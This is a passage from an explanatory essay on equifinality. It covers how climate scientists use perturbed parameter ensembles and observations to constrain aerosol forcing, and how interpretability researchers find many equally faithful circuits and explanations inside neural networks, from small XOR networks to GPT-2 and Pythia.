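An error in the aerosol forcing can therefore compensate for an error in the sensitivity. Burning fossil fuels produces both greenhouse gases and aerosols, so the two rose together for much of the record, like the equal inputs x1 and x2 in the catchment example, but they diverge in the future we want to predict.

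Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this pattern across a wide range of working simulators. Total human forcing in their twentieth-century simulations differed by a factor of two, and simulators with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold. This relationship would appear even if developers never adjusted the aerosols on purpose and only discarded versions that warmed too much or too little.

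The temperature record does rule out some values. In the example, an aerosol forcing of −3 would make the total zero, and no sensitivity could then produce warming. Compensating errors also matter less for some questions. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that studies of whether humans have changed the climate look for a pattern of warming in space and time, and scale it to fit the observations. An error in the size of the forcing or the response should therefore not affect their conclusion if the pattern is right.

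Estimates of aerosol forcing have improved slowly. *Bounding Global Aerosol Radiative Forcing of Climate Change* gives the IPCC's 90% ranges as −2.2 to −0.5 in the 2007 report and −1.9 to −0.1 in the next one. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate simulators, uses a range of −2.0 to −0.5 from a 2021 assessment. In one required simulation, only human-made aerosols change, and a simulator passes if its forcing falls within that range and the planet cools. This test should catch some simulators that reproduce past warming through compensating errors, but all three in the table would pass.

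### Many versions of one simulator

The simulators Kiehl compared came from different developers and differed in both equations and parameter values, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A perturbed parameter ensemble, such as the HadCM3 runs on volunteers' computers, isolates the effect of the parameters because every run uses the same equations. Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2025), in *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*, say that five to ten runs per parameter are typically enough to train a useful emulator.

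They argue that showing a single well-tuned version hides how much the predictions of other well-tuned versions would differ. For example, an international comparison included the Japanese simulator MIROC3 with only one choice of parameters. Later ensembles showed that the same equations were compatible with climate sensitivities from 4 to 10 °C, and that the version in the comparison had been at the lower end. Anyone who saw only that version would have underestimated the range of warming that the equations allowed.

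### Nine thousand measurements

Scientists at the University of Leeds have used these ensembles to test whether measurements of today's aerosols and clouds can determine the forcing. Johnson, Regayre and colleagues (2020), in *Robust observational constraint of uncertain aerosol processes and emissions*, ran the Met Office simulator HadGEM3-UKCA 235 times, varying 26 parameters for emissions, particle sizes, chemistry and the removal of particles from the air. They then used emulators to estimate the simulator's output for a million parameter sets and compared these estimates with 9,464 monthly measurements from ground stations, ships and aircraft. The measurements covered six properties, including haziness, the mass of sulfate and the number of particles.

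The comparison ruled out nearly 98% of the parameter sets, but the 95% ranges for the forcing changed much less:

| Aerosol forcing | Before | After | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through clouds | −2.84 to −1.15 | −2.88 to −1.28 | 6% |
| Direct, by reflecting and absorbing sunlight | −0.44 to −0.09 | −0.32 to −0.10 | 34% |
| Total | −3.17 to −1.29 | −3.15 to −1.41 | 8% |

Some of the remaining values for aerosol forcing were negative enough to outweigh the effect of greenhouse gases, which would mean a net cooling influence since industrialisation. The temperature record makes such values very hard to believe, but thousands of aerosol measurements had not ruled them out.

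Part of the explanation is that, with 26 parameters, ruling out 98% of the combinations can leave most of each parameter's range. If the researchers had shortened every range equally, each would still have had 86% of its original length, because 0.86 to the 26th power is about 0.02. The percentage also depends on how strict the tests are. Johnson and colleagues set the test for each property in each month so that about three-quarters of the parameter sets would pass.

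Parameter sets that produce the same aerosols today can produce different forcings, because forcing depends on how aerosols have changed since before industrialisation. Suppose an instrument counts 300 particles per cubic centimetre over part of the ocean. In one parameter set, 100 are natural and 200 come from industry. In another, 200 are natural and 100 come from industry. Both match the count, but industry has tripled the number of particles in the first case and raised it by only half in the second. Clouds respond roughly to the proportional change, so the first parameter set gives a much stronger forcing. A more precise count wouldn't tell them apart, because it would still give only the total.

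Something similar happened in the real comparison, where two changes partly cancelled out. The measurements fit better with lower industrial emissions, which weaken the forcing, and with less sea spray, which strengthens it by making the unpolluted air cleaner. Carslaw and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lee and others in which this kind of compensation was so strong that even measurements with arbitrarily small errors did not narrow the range of possible forcing.

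Johnson and colleagues had not expected to learn much about the forcing through clouds, since they used no measurements of clouds. Their result shows that a large number of observations can be informative about something other than the quantity of interest, not that observations in general are uninformative.

### When measurements conflict

Johnson and colleagues also used one kind of measurement at a time. With sulfate alone, the direct forcing was between −0.22 and −0.10, within one standard deviation of the mean. With PM2.5, the mass of all fine particles, it was between −0.36 and −0.20. A researcher who had only one of these datasets could have reported a fairly narrow range without any sign that the other dataset gave a mostly different one.

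When the researchers used all the measurements together, the surviving parameter sets were a compromise. For January, they produced about 40% too little fine-particle mass and 50% too much sulfate. The cause is probably a structural error in HadGEM3-UKCA, which left out nitrate particles. Nitrate adds to fine-particle mass in the northern winter, so parameter sets with too much sulfate could make up some of the missing mass.

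The researchers had no good estimate of the simulator's discrepancy for so many places and months, so they set it to zero. To avoid rejecting every parameter set, they left out measurements that nearly all the sets missed, and allowed each set to miss a certain number of the others. These looser tests are another reason the range of forcing narrowed so little. Adding a measurement normally rules out more parameter sets, but if it conflicts with the others and the researchers loosen the tests to accommodate it, the final range can widen.

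### Choosing observations that bear on the forcing

Regayre, Deaconu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying climate model structural inconsistencies allows for tight constraint*, looked for such conflicts before narrowing the range of forcing estimates. They ran UKESM1, the first version of the UK Earth System Model, 221 times, varying 37 parameters, and again used emulators to obtain a million parameter sets. They compared these with about 450 satellite observations, mostly of clouds over five ocean regions. For each pair of observations in a region, they selected the parameter sets that best matched one and checked whether the match to the other got better or worse.

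Over the North Atlantic, the parameter sets that matched the number of cloud droplets in November also matched the reflected sunlight and, in every month but April, the cloud cover. But in most months they did not match the amount of water in the clouds. The sets that matched November's cloud water did not match the reflected sunlight or the cloud cover. Regayre and colleagues suspect that the cause is the simulator's treatment of rain, which removes water from a cloud without consistently removing droplets.

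They kept the 225 observations that were compatible with the droplet numbers. From these they picked the one that most narrowed the range of the forcing through clouds, then added others one at a time. With only 13 observations, the 90% range for that forcing shrank by nearly 70%. The range for the total forcing shrank by more than half, from between −1.8 and 0.9 to between −1.3 and −0.1. Adding more observations widened the range again.

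The most useful observation was the difference in droplet numbers between the northern and southern oceans in August, which on its own narrowed the range of possible forcing through clouds by about 44%. The northern oceans are polluted and the southern ones are relatively clean, so this difference resembles the change since industrialisation. In the particle example, this is like finding a clean stretch of ocean and counting the natural particles there.

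Jia, Quaas and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal choice of proxy for cloud condensation nuclei reduces uncertainty*, also found that the choice of observation matters when they compared several stand-ins for the particles on which cloud droplets form. Using the number of these particles near the surface gave an error of 5% in the predicted forcing through clouds, whereas using the haziness of the air gave an error of 60%. With the best choice, the uncertainty fell from 66% to 43%.

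The 2023 result needs some caution. Regayre and colleagues excluded about half of the observations because they conflicted with droplet numbers, then selected from the rest according to how much they narrowed the answer. If they had started from cloud water instead of droplet numbers, they would have kept different parameter sets and might have found a different forcing. They acknowledge that fixing the simulator could change their central estimate. Their procedure always kept at least 5,000 of the million parameter sets, so unlike the history matching of HadCM3, it could not have rejected them all.

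The starting range was also too wide. *Remaining aerosol forcing uncertainty after observational constraint* (Regayre, Prévost and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 55% of the original uncertainty in the forcing through clouds to the size of newly emitted sulfate particles, mainly because a tenth of the parameter sets had implausibly small particles. Removing those sets produced some of the 70% reduction. However, the 2023 researchers got a similar range when they began with all 225 observations and removed them one by one. The lower limit of −1.3 also agrees fairly well with studies based on the temperature record, which give limits between about −1.8 and −1.3.

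*Bayesian History Matching and Uncertainty Analysis in Atmospheric Modelling* (Owen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) has since applied history matching to UKESM1, explicitly allowing for discrepancy and observational errors. It reports "a greater constraint" on the forcing, but the conference abstract doesn't include a number or identify the result used for comparison. Allowing for discrepancy can't explain the improvement by itself, since it makes parameter sets harder to reject. The careful selection of outputs and more efficient search of the parameter space are more likely reasons.

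### Whether the surviving parameter sets agree

The percentage of parameter sets ruled out is a poor guide to how much scientists have learned about the forcing. A better guide is how closely the forcing values calculated from the surviving sets agree. The same test applies to a claim about an AI system's motive. When several goals fit the system's past behaviour, researchers can work out what each implies for the situation that worries them. If all the goals imply the same behaviour there, it may not matter which is right.

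Agreement among candidate models is reassuring only if the candidates were varied enough to begin with. Rammay and colleagues matched ensembles using a coarse reservoir simulator. The ensembles agreed closely about future production, but nearly all of their forecast ranges were wrong.

Parameter sets can also agree on one quantity but not on another. After using the 13 observations to narrow the range of estimates for global forcing through clouds, Regayre and colleagues mapped the remaining uncertainty in each region. The observations had reduced the uncertainty by 60% to 80% over the northern oceans, but by less than 30% over parts of the South Pacific. Over much of inland China they had reduced it by less than about 10%, leaving a range of more than 10 watts per square metre. The surviving sets were therefore much more useful for estimating the global average than for studying the climate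 of China.

Nearly half of the remaining uncertainty in the global average came from sea spray, the rate at which particles settle out of the air, and a sulfur gas that forms naturally in the ocean. Regayre and colleagues suggest taking measurements over remote oceans, where there is little pollution to obscure the natural particles. Carslaw and colleagues also recommend using observations to constrain processes as well as the resulting state of the atmosphere. High emissions with fast removal can produce the same particle count as low emissions with slow removal, but measuring the removal rate can distinguish them.

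## Small neural networks whose explanations can all be counted

The aerosol researchers tested a million parameter sets, but with 26 or more parameters, that many sets cover the possibilities only sparsely, and nobody knows what they missed. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of identifiability by training neural networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They wanted to know whether the tests that interpretability researchers already use would rule out all but one explanation.

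One of their networks computes XOR, or "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network's neurons form layers, and each neuron adds up the numbers from the previous layer, weighted by connection strength, and passes on a number called its activation. No single neuron of this kind can compute XOR, so the neurons between input and output must carry out an intermediate step, which an explanation has to describe.

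XOR has only four possible inputs, so four runs show everything the network does on the task. A hydrologist would need an error-free record of every possible storm to be in the same position.

### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", a researcher first looks for a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. The circuit must have zero error, which means that it still gives the full network's output for every input after the researcher removes the rest of the network.

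The interpretation then assigns each neuron in the circuit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, and a rule for reading its activation as 0 or 1. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0 and at least 0.8 otherwise. If we read low activations as 0 and high ones as 1, the neuron computes OR. The interpretation is consistent if, for every input, each neuron's value equals the result of applying its operation to the values of the neurons that feed it.

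The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", begins with an algorithm and looks for it inside the network. One algorithm for XOR uses two intermediate values, P and Q:

P = x1 OR x2

Q = NOT (x1 AND x2)

output = P AND Q

A mapping states which neurons hold P and which hold Q. Researchers test it with interchange interventions, which copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Here is what the algorithm predicts when P comes from a different input:

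| Run | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0, 0), with P copied from (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a neuron holds P, copying its activation from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 0) should change the network's output from 0 to 1. If the output stays at 0, the mapping fails on that swap. With four inputs to run and four to copy from, there are 16 swaps for P alone. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's, so a perfect mapping scores 100%.

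This test is harder to pass than a comparison of ordinary outputs, because some swaps create combinations that never occur in a normal run. For example, P and Q are never both 0 in a normal run, but both are 0 if P's value is taken from a run on (0, 0) while the network processes (1, 1).

### How many explanations passed

In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total for a network with four possible inputs. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 perfect mappings. All were minimal, meaning that they included no unnecessary neurons.

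These explanations all fit perfectly, although equifinality requires only an acceptable fit. Accepting a score of 95% could only have added more explanations. Researchers often have to settle for an imperfect score, but the underlying theory offers little guidance on how to judge one. Interchange interventions test for a relation called *causal abstraction*. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this relation either holds or doesn't, which makes partial explanations hard to reason about.

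The median number of explanations rose with the size of the network, from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

Some of this growth occurs simply because larger networks have more possible circuits. Two layers of three neurons have nine connections between them, which form 512 possible subsets. Two layers of five have 25 connections and more than 33 million subsets. The number of perfect circuits can therefore rise even if a smaller share of the candidates passes. The raw count depends heavily on the initial number of candidates, just as the percentage of parameter space that climate scientists rule out depends on the size of the space they started with.

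Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and found 3,209 circuits in it that passed, so the problem is not limited to logic puzzles with four inputs.

Training a network on more logical tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. This resembles adding a new kind of observation, like the water pressure measurements that ruled out most of Ebel and Loague's simulations. A neuron that serves several tasks must have activations that suit all of them, which rules out some explanations that would have worked for one task.

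But training on a new task produces a different network, whereas adding an instrument doesn't change the catchment. Some of the reduction may have come from the network having less room for duplicate circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* gives some support for this. It studied small networks trained on logical tasks and found that wider layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks to more redundancy.

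### Real rivals and re-descriptions

Many of the forty-five thousand explanations may be the same explanation with different labels. The neuron in the earlier example computes OR if we read a high activation as 1. If we read a high activation as 0 instead, it computes the opposite, NOR, and the next neuron's operation has to change to match, but both readings agree on what the network does. In one of Méloux and colleagues' examples, two formulas use exactly the same neurons and differ only in this way. The number of possible labellings doubles with each intermediate neuron, so a circuit with five has 2⁵, or 32.

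Other interpretations differ only about situations that never arise in normal operation. XOR can also be computed by combining two values, "x1 but not x2" and "x2 but not x1". These are never both 1, so we can call the last step either OR or XOR without contradicting any of the four runs. Méloux and colleagues give a similar example. A researcher can distinguish the two interpretations by forcing both values to 1, since OR then gives 1 and XOR gives 0. The choice doesn't affect predictions of normal behaviour, but it matters to anyone who plans to change the network's activations.

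Two perfect mappings can also place the same algorithm in different neurons, which Méloux and colleagues count as a conflict. Some of these conflicts may be mild. If one neuron computes P and passes it to another in the next layer, copying either neuron's activation could change the output in the same way, and each mapping would correctly identify one stage of the same computation. The mappings contradict each other only if each is taken to show the only place where the network holds P. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also reports circuits in pretrained language models that looked different but were functionally interchangeable.

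The differences between explanations matter most when they involve different algorithms. An explanation in which a neuron detects "at least one input is 1" and another in which it detects "only the first input is 1" differ on the network's intermediate steps. Dismissing the less familiar algorithm as an artefact of counting would be risky. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks used a known algorithm, called the Clock. Others used one that nobody had described before, the Pizza. Small changes to the training settings or starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, in which case two explanations could both be true but incomplete.

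Méloux and colleagues' totals do not show how many of the explanations really compete with one another. The 85 circuits are not relabelled versions of one another, since relabelling leaves the neurons and connections the same, but some of the larger circuits may just be smaller ones with unnecessary connections added. Requiring the 159 mappings to be minimal rules out that kind of addition, though some may still be relabelled versions of others.

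A perfect interchange score also means less when the mapping can be complicated. Researchers sometimes look for P in a pattern across many neurons and extract it with a mathematical function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this function can be anything, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. The 159 perfect mappings simply name neurons, which allows far less freedom, so they are not just a product of overly flexible functions.

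Networks with random weights are a useful check on interpretability methods, like the dummy parameters that Roe and colleagues added to a model of an oil reservoir. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up to Méloux and colleagues' study, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The follow-up recommends running each interpretability method on randomised networks to see how good an explanation it produces when there is nothing to explain.

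### Why choosing the sparsest explanation is not enough

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, which here might mean the circuit with the fewest neurons or connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny example to show why this rule may not single out one explanation. A network has one input, X, and two internal neurons, A and B, that both copy it. The output is A OR B, so it always equals X, and a circuit using only A fits as well and is as simple as one using only B.

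Three circuits have zero error: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest eliminates the pair but leaves a tie between A and B. Since the two neurons are exactly alike, any rule that treats them alike will also leave a tie.

Interventions do settle the choice between circuits, in favour of the one that the smallest-circuit rule eliminated. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts the results of both interventions.

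An explanation that has failed one intervention stays ruled out when more are added, so the set of perfect explanations can never grow. The two routes are easy to see in this example, but in a large network a spare route may become active only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions, on which inputs, will expose it.

"Smallest" is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal circuit" and illustrates them with a toy network that combines five components by XOR. The second and third components always have the same value, so they cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one makes it wrong. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at a circuit that contains the unnecessary pair.

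Another option is to train networks to be sparse from the start, for example by penalising large weights so that many shrink to zero. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak association between such methods and having a single circuit.

### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets us predict and control what the network does. They also suggest that researchers who want a unique explanation could use stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

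Stricter criteria can rule out good explanations along with bad ones. In 2023 Makelov and others warned that some interventions on activation patterns create "interpretability illusions", which look like explanations but may not reflect how the network normally works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion.

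A practical approach has also become influential for other reasons. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and began measuring its progress on concrete tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with an example from the AI company Anthropic, where directly adjusting a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

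The pragmatic reply is right that people can use an explanation without knowing that it is the only one, provided the others make the same prediction about the case in question. But controlling a network can require more knowledge than predicting its outputs. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the network with neurons A and B from ever outputting 1, and has found the circuit that contains only A. That circuit predicts every output correctly, but removing A changes nothing because B still carries the signal. The engineer needs to know about both routes to stop the network from outputting 1.

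Anyone who hopes to recover the one algorithm that a network really uses needs evidence that singles it out, so for that purpose identifiability is unavoidable. Researchers can also make a narrower claim that several explanations have in common. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out which claims a limited number of interventions can establish, and how many it takes. They consider every possible mechanism that would make the claim false and find the one that the experiment would have most trouble distinguishing from the real network. If D is the average information that each trial gives for telling those two apart, and α is the acceptable chance of wrongly asserting the claim, the experiment needs on average at least

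ln(1/α) / D

trials. With α at 5% and D at 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough, and the researcher needs a different kind of intervention or measurement.

One claim of this narrower kind is that some set of at most three neurons carries the answer. Finding several such sets doesn't undermine the claim, because it requires only one. He and colleagues tested every set of neurons in 30 small networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, a longer version of XOR. They counted a set as carrying the answer if copying its activations from another input had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. The smallest such set had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The claim is therefore true of 29 of the 30 networks, although all 30 performed the task with perfect accuracy.

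## Neuron groups and circuits in language models

Researchers can test every small set of neurons in a network with only a few dozen. A language model with two to four billion parameters has more than 200,000 neurons, so researchers usually choose a group that seems important and intervene on it. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. When Cammarata removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When he instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability was 0.91.

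The experiment is good evidence that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't show that all 18 are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect. Ömer Tekin Yavuz, an engineer at a Turkish software company, studied both questions in smaller models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026).

The neurons discussed here are in a language model's MLP blocks. Each layer has one MLP block and several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the units produced by sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into cleaner parts. Many researchers had used sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were too muddled to interpret.

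### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Another asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The three models in this experiment got nearly every step right when it was asked separately, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right. For each model, Yavuz kept 10 or 11 questions that it had answered correctly and with some confidence.

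Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, where the answer is "Simba". Yavuz then copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question, which is called patching. For each question, these were neurons whose copied values strongly favoured "Simba" over "Scar". A language model scores every possible next word, and the margin is the score of "Scar" minus that of "Simba". The answer changes from "Scar" to "Simba" when the margin falls below zero.

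Twelve neurons have 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, so Yavuz could test them all:

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped a question | Smallest subset for *The Lion King* | Flipped questions with non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 | 7 of 8 |

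Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Flipping an answer rarely required patching the full group, and for many questions either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough.

Simple addition could produce two such subsets even if there is only one mechanism. Suppose the margin is 4 and each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 1. Any five neurons will flip the answer, and 12 neurons include two separate groups of five. If the margin is 7, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so in this example the existence of separate groups depends only on the model's confidence.

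The measurements largely fit this picture. The summed effects of single neurons, scaled down somewhat, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets in a typical question. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this link exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the results for Qwen. The search covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so a question without non-overlapping subsets among them may have some elsewhere in the model.

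### Neurons that matter to every answer

In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. This time the intervention was zero ablation, which sets activations to zero. Ablating 12 selected neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The individual effects of the 12 neurons added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Ablating the same group also reduced the margin on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

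Yavuz found neurons that met the usual standards for helping the model recall capitals, but copying in their activations from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around 2.5. The neurons supplied something the model needed, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other city.

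Ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, shows whether the output depends on the neuron's activity at all, including any part that is the same for every input. Patching, which copies in the neuron's activation from a similar input, tests only the part that varies between inputs. If the output depends only on the constant part, ablating the neuron changes the output but patching it does not.

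Patching can also mislead. In the two-step questions, copying activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by about 85% to 92%, though not enough to flip a typical answer. Part of the original effect therefore came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". A comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this, just as it did not reveal the constant activations in the capital-city experiment.

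### Circuits with few connections in common

A list of neurons leaves out how they connect. To find whole circuits, researchers usually represent a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes if the output of the first is part of the input to the second. A search algorithm keeps a small share of the edges and disables the rest. Researchers call the resulting circuit faithful if it still performs the task about as well as the full model.

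A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how researchers disable edges. If they replace the values on those edges with values from a slightly altered input, much of the original information may survive. A circuit can pass that test but fail when they set the same values to zero.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used zero ablation to ask whether one task could have several faithful circuits. Their main example tested whether GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, would continue a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a ring to" with "Anna". After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

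The two circuits for the name task contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. The circuits shared 64% of their nodes, so they used many of the same components but connected them differently. The edge overlap was between 4% and 11% on all the tasks tested.

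After 20 searches on the name task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but with those 11 alone, the model got more than 90% of the answers right. Chen and colleagues then narrowed them down to three edges that form a single path from input to output, and with this path alone the model got 87% right. They conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task and no essential core. But a percentage of overlap counts every edge equally, so it doesn't show that these 11 were unusually important.

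Chen and colleagues argue that even the three edges are dispensable, because removing any one from the full model left its accuracy above 99%. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing between two names. A search that excluded all three found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

The researchers did find good circuits without the three edges when they split the task by word order. The repeated name comes first in half of the sentences, as in "Tom and Anna", and second in the other half. Within each half, the right answer is always in the same position. The alternative circuits may therefore have been solving an easier problem, since they could succeed by copying the name in that position without detecting which name is repeated.

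### Spare parts and separate routes

Language models can compensate for damage. In GPT-2, Wang and others found backup attention heads that do little until someone removes the heads that normally supply the name completing a sentence. McGrath and others described similar behaviour in 2023 as the "hydra effect". Removing a component can therefore make it look unimportant even when the model normally relies heavily on it.

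Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are different because they are already active in the intact model. But their removal test casts doubt on whether the circuits are separate routes. If they were, the model should still work without the first circuit, since 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges would remain. Instead, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit. The search was also designed to favour circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it was unlikely to find a route that the model could do without.

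Chen and colleagues found more similar circuits when they used a stricter test. Using another search method, they first required only that a circuit rank the right name above the wrong one, and the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6%. When they required the circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the minimum overlap rose to 34%. As in hydrology, the stricter test excluded some of the alternatives. However, the researchers suspect that some of the additional shared edges have more to do with the model's general output than with the name task.

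### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that large networks should contain many faithful circuits. They make three assumptions:

- Each edge adds a contribution to the model's running total, and disabling the edge only removes that contribution.
- The effects on the output scores are approximately linear, so a circuit's effect is the sum of the effects of its edges.
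- The model's preferred answer leads by at least γ on every prompt, and restricting the model to a circuit changes each score by less than γ/2.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Describe each circuit by D numbers, which give its effect on every output score for every prompt in the test.
2. Divide the range of each number into intervals of width δ. If a circuit has s edges and no edge changes a score by more than B, the descriptions fall into at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D boxes.
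3. Count the circuits. A graph with E edges has C(E, s) circuits of size s, where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s edges from E. If C(E, s) is greater than K, two circuits must fall into the same box, so their effects on every score differ by at most δ.
4. Let V be the largest number of circuits that could overlap heavily with any given one. If C(E, s)/K is greater than 1 + V, at least one box has so many circuits that two of them must have little overlap.

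For example, a graph with 10 edges has 252 circuits of five edges. If there are only 100 boxes, some circuits must share a box. Under the third assumption, the circuits give the same answers as the full model.

Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but they could agree on wrong answers. The conclusion that they match the full model depends on the starting assumption that restricting the model to a circuit barely changes its scores.

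The counting condition is also hard to meet. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block, which gives 156 removable contributions in the proof and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. With D scores, even two intervals per score give 2^D boxes, so counting can't guarantee a match once the test includes 156 scores. The experiments used a graph with many more edges, which raises the limit on the number of scores but doesn't remove it. The experiments are better evidence for multiple circuits than the proof is.

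### Different connections, same computation

Jingcheng Niu, who worked on that study, also worked on *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which interprets differences between circuits in nearly the opposite way. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. The model reads a series of unrelated words, then the first few again, and has to produce the word that followed them before. For each model, the researchers searched for circuits using words from each of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and using a mixture. They ran each search on three samples of words, which gave 75 circuits in total.

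In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, while circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 38.5%. Most of the variation therefore came from the search itself, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. They started with the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions and added the edges found for only one. Extra edges that performed a computation specific to rare words should mainly improve performance on rare words. In the largest model, the extra edges improved accuracy by about 76 percentage points on the kind of words they were found for and 73 points on the others. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered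 at least 99% of the accuracy missing when only the edges shared by all five were used.

They also copied the full model's internal state between runs on words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band and across bands gave almost the same results. This shows that these models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence about how they reached the answer, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where two different computations could already have produced the same representation.

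To check that these tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules. One cue required copying a word from the prompt, and another required using a memorised table. In six networks, removing attention heads impaired only the copying, and removing MLP blocks impaired only the use of the table. When the researchers applied their circuit search and transfer test to these networks, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule.

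The tests can therefore tell two mechanisms apart, at least when they are as different as copying and memory, but might miss a subtler difference in a large model. The main finding also concerns a change in word frequency, which gives little reason to expect a new algorithm. The finding shows that different edge lists do not prove different mechanisms, but it does not show that every pair of faithful circuits performs the same computation.

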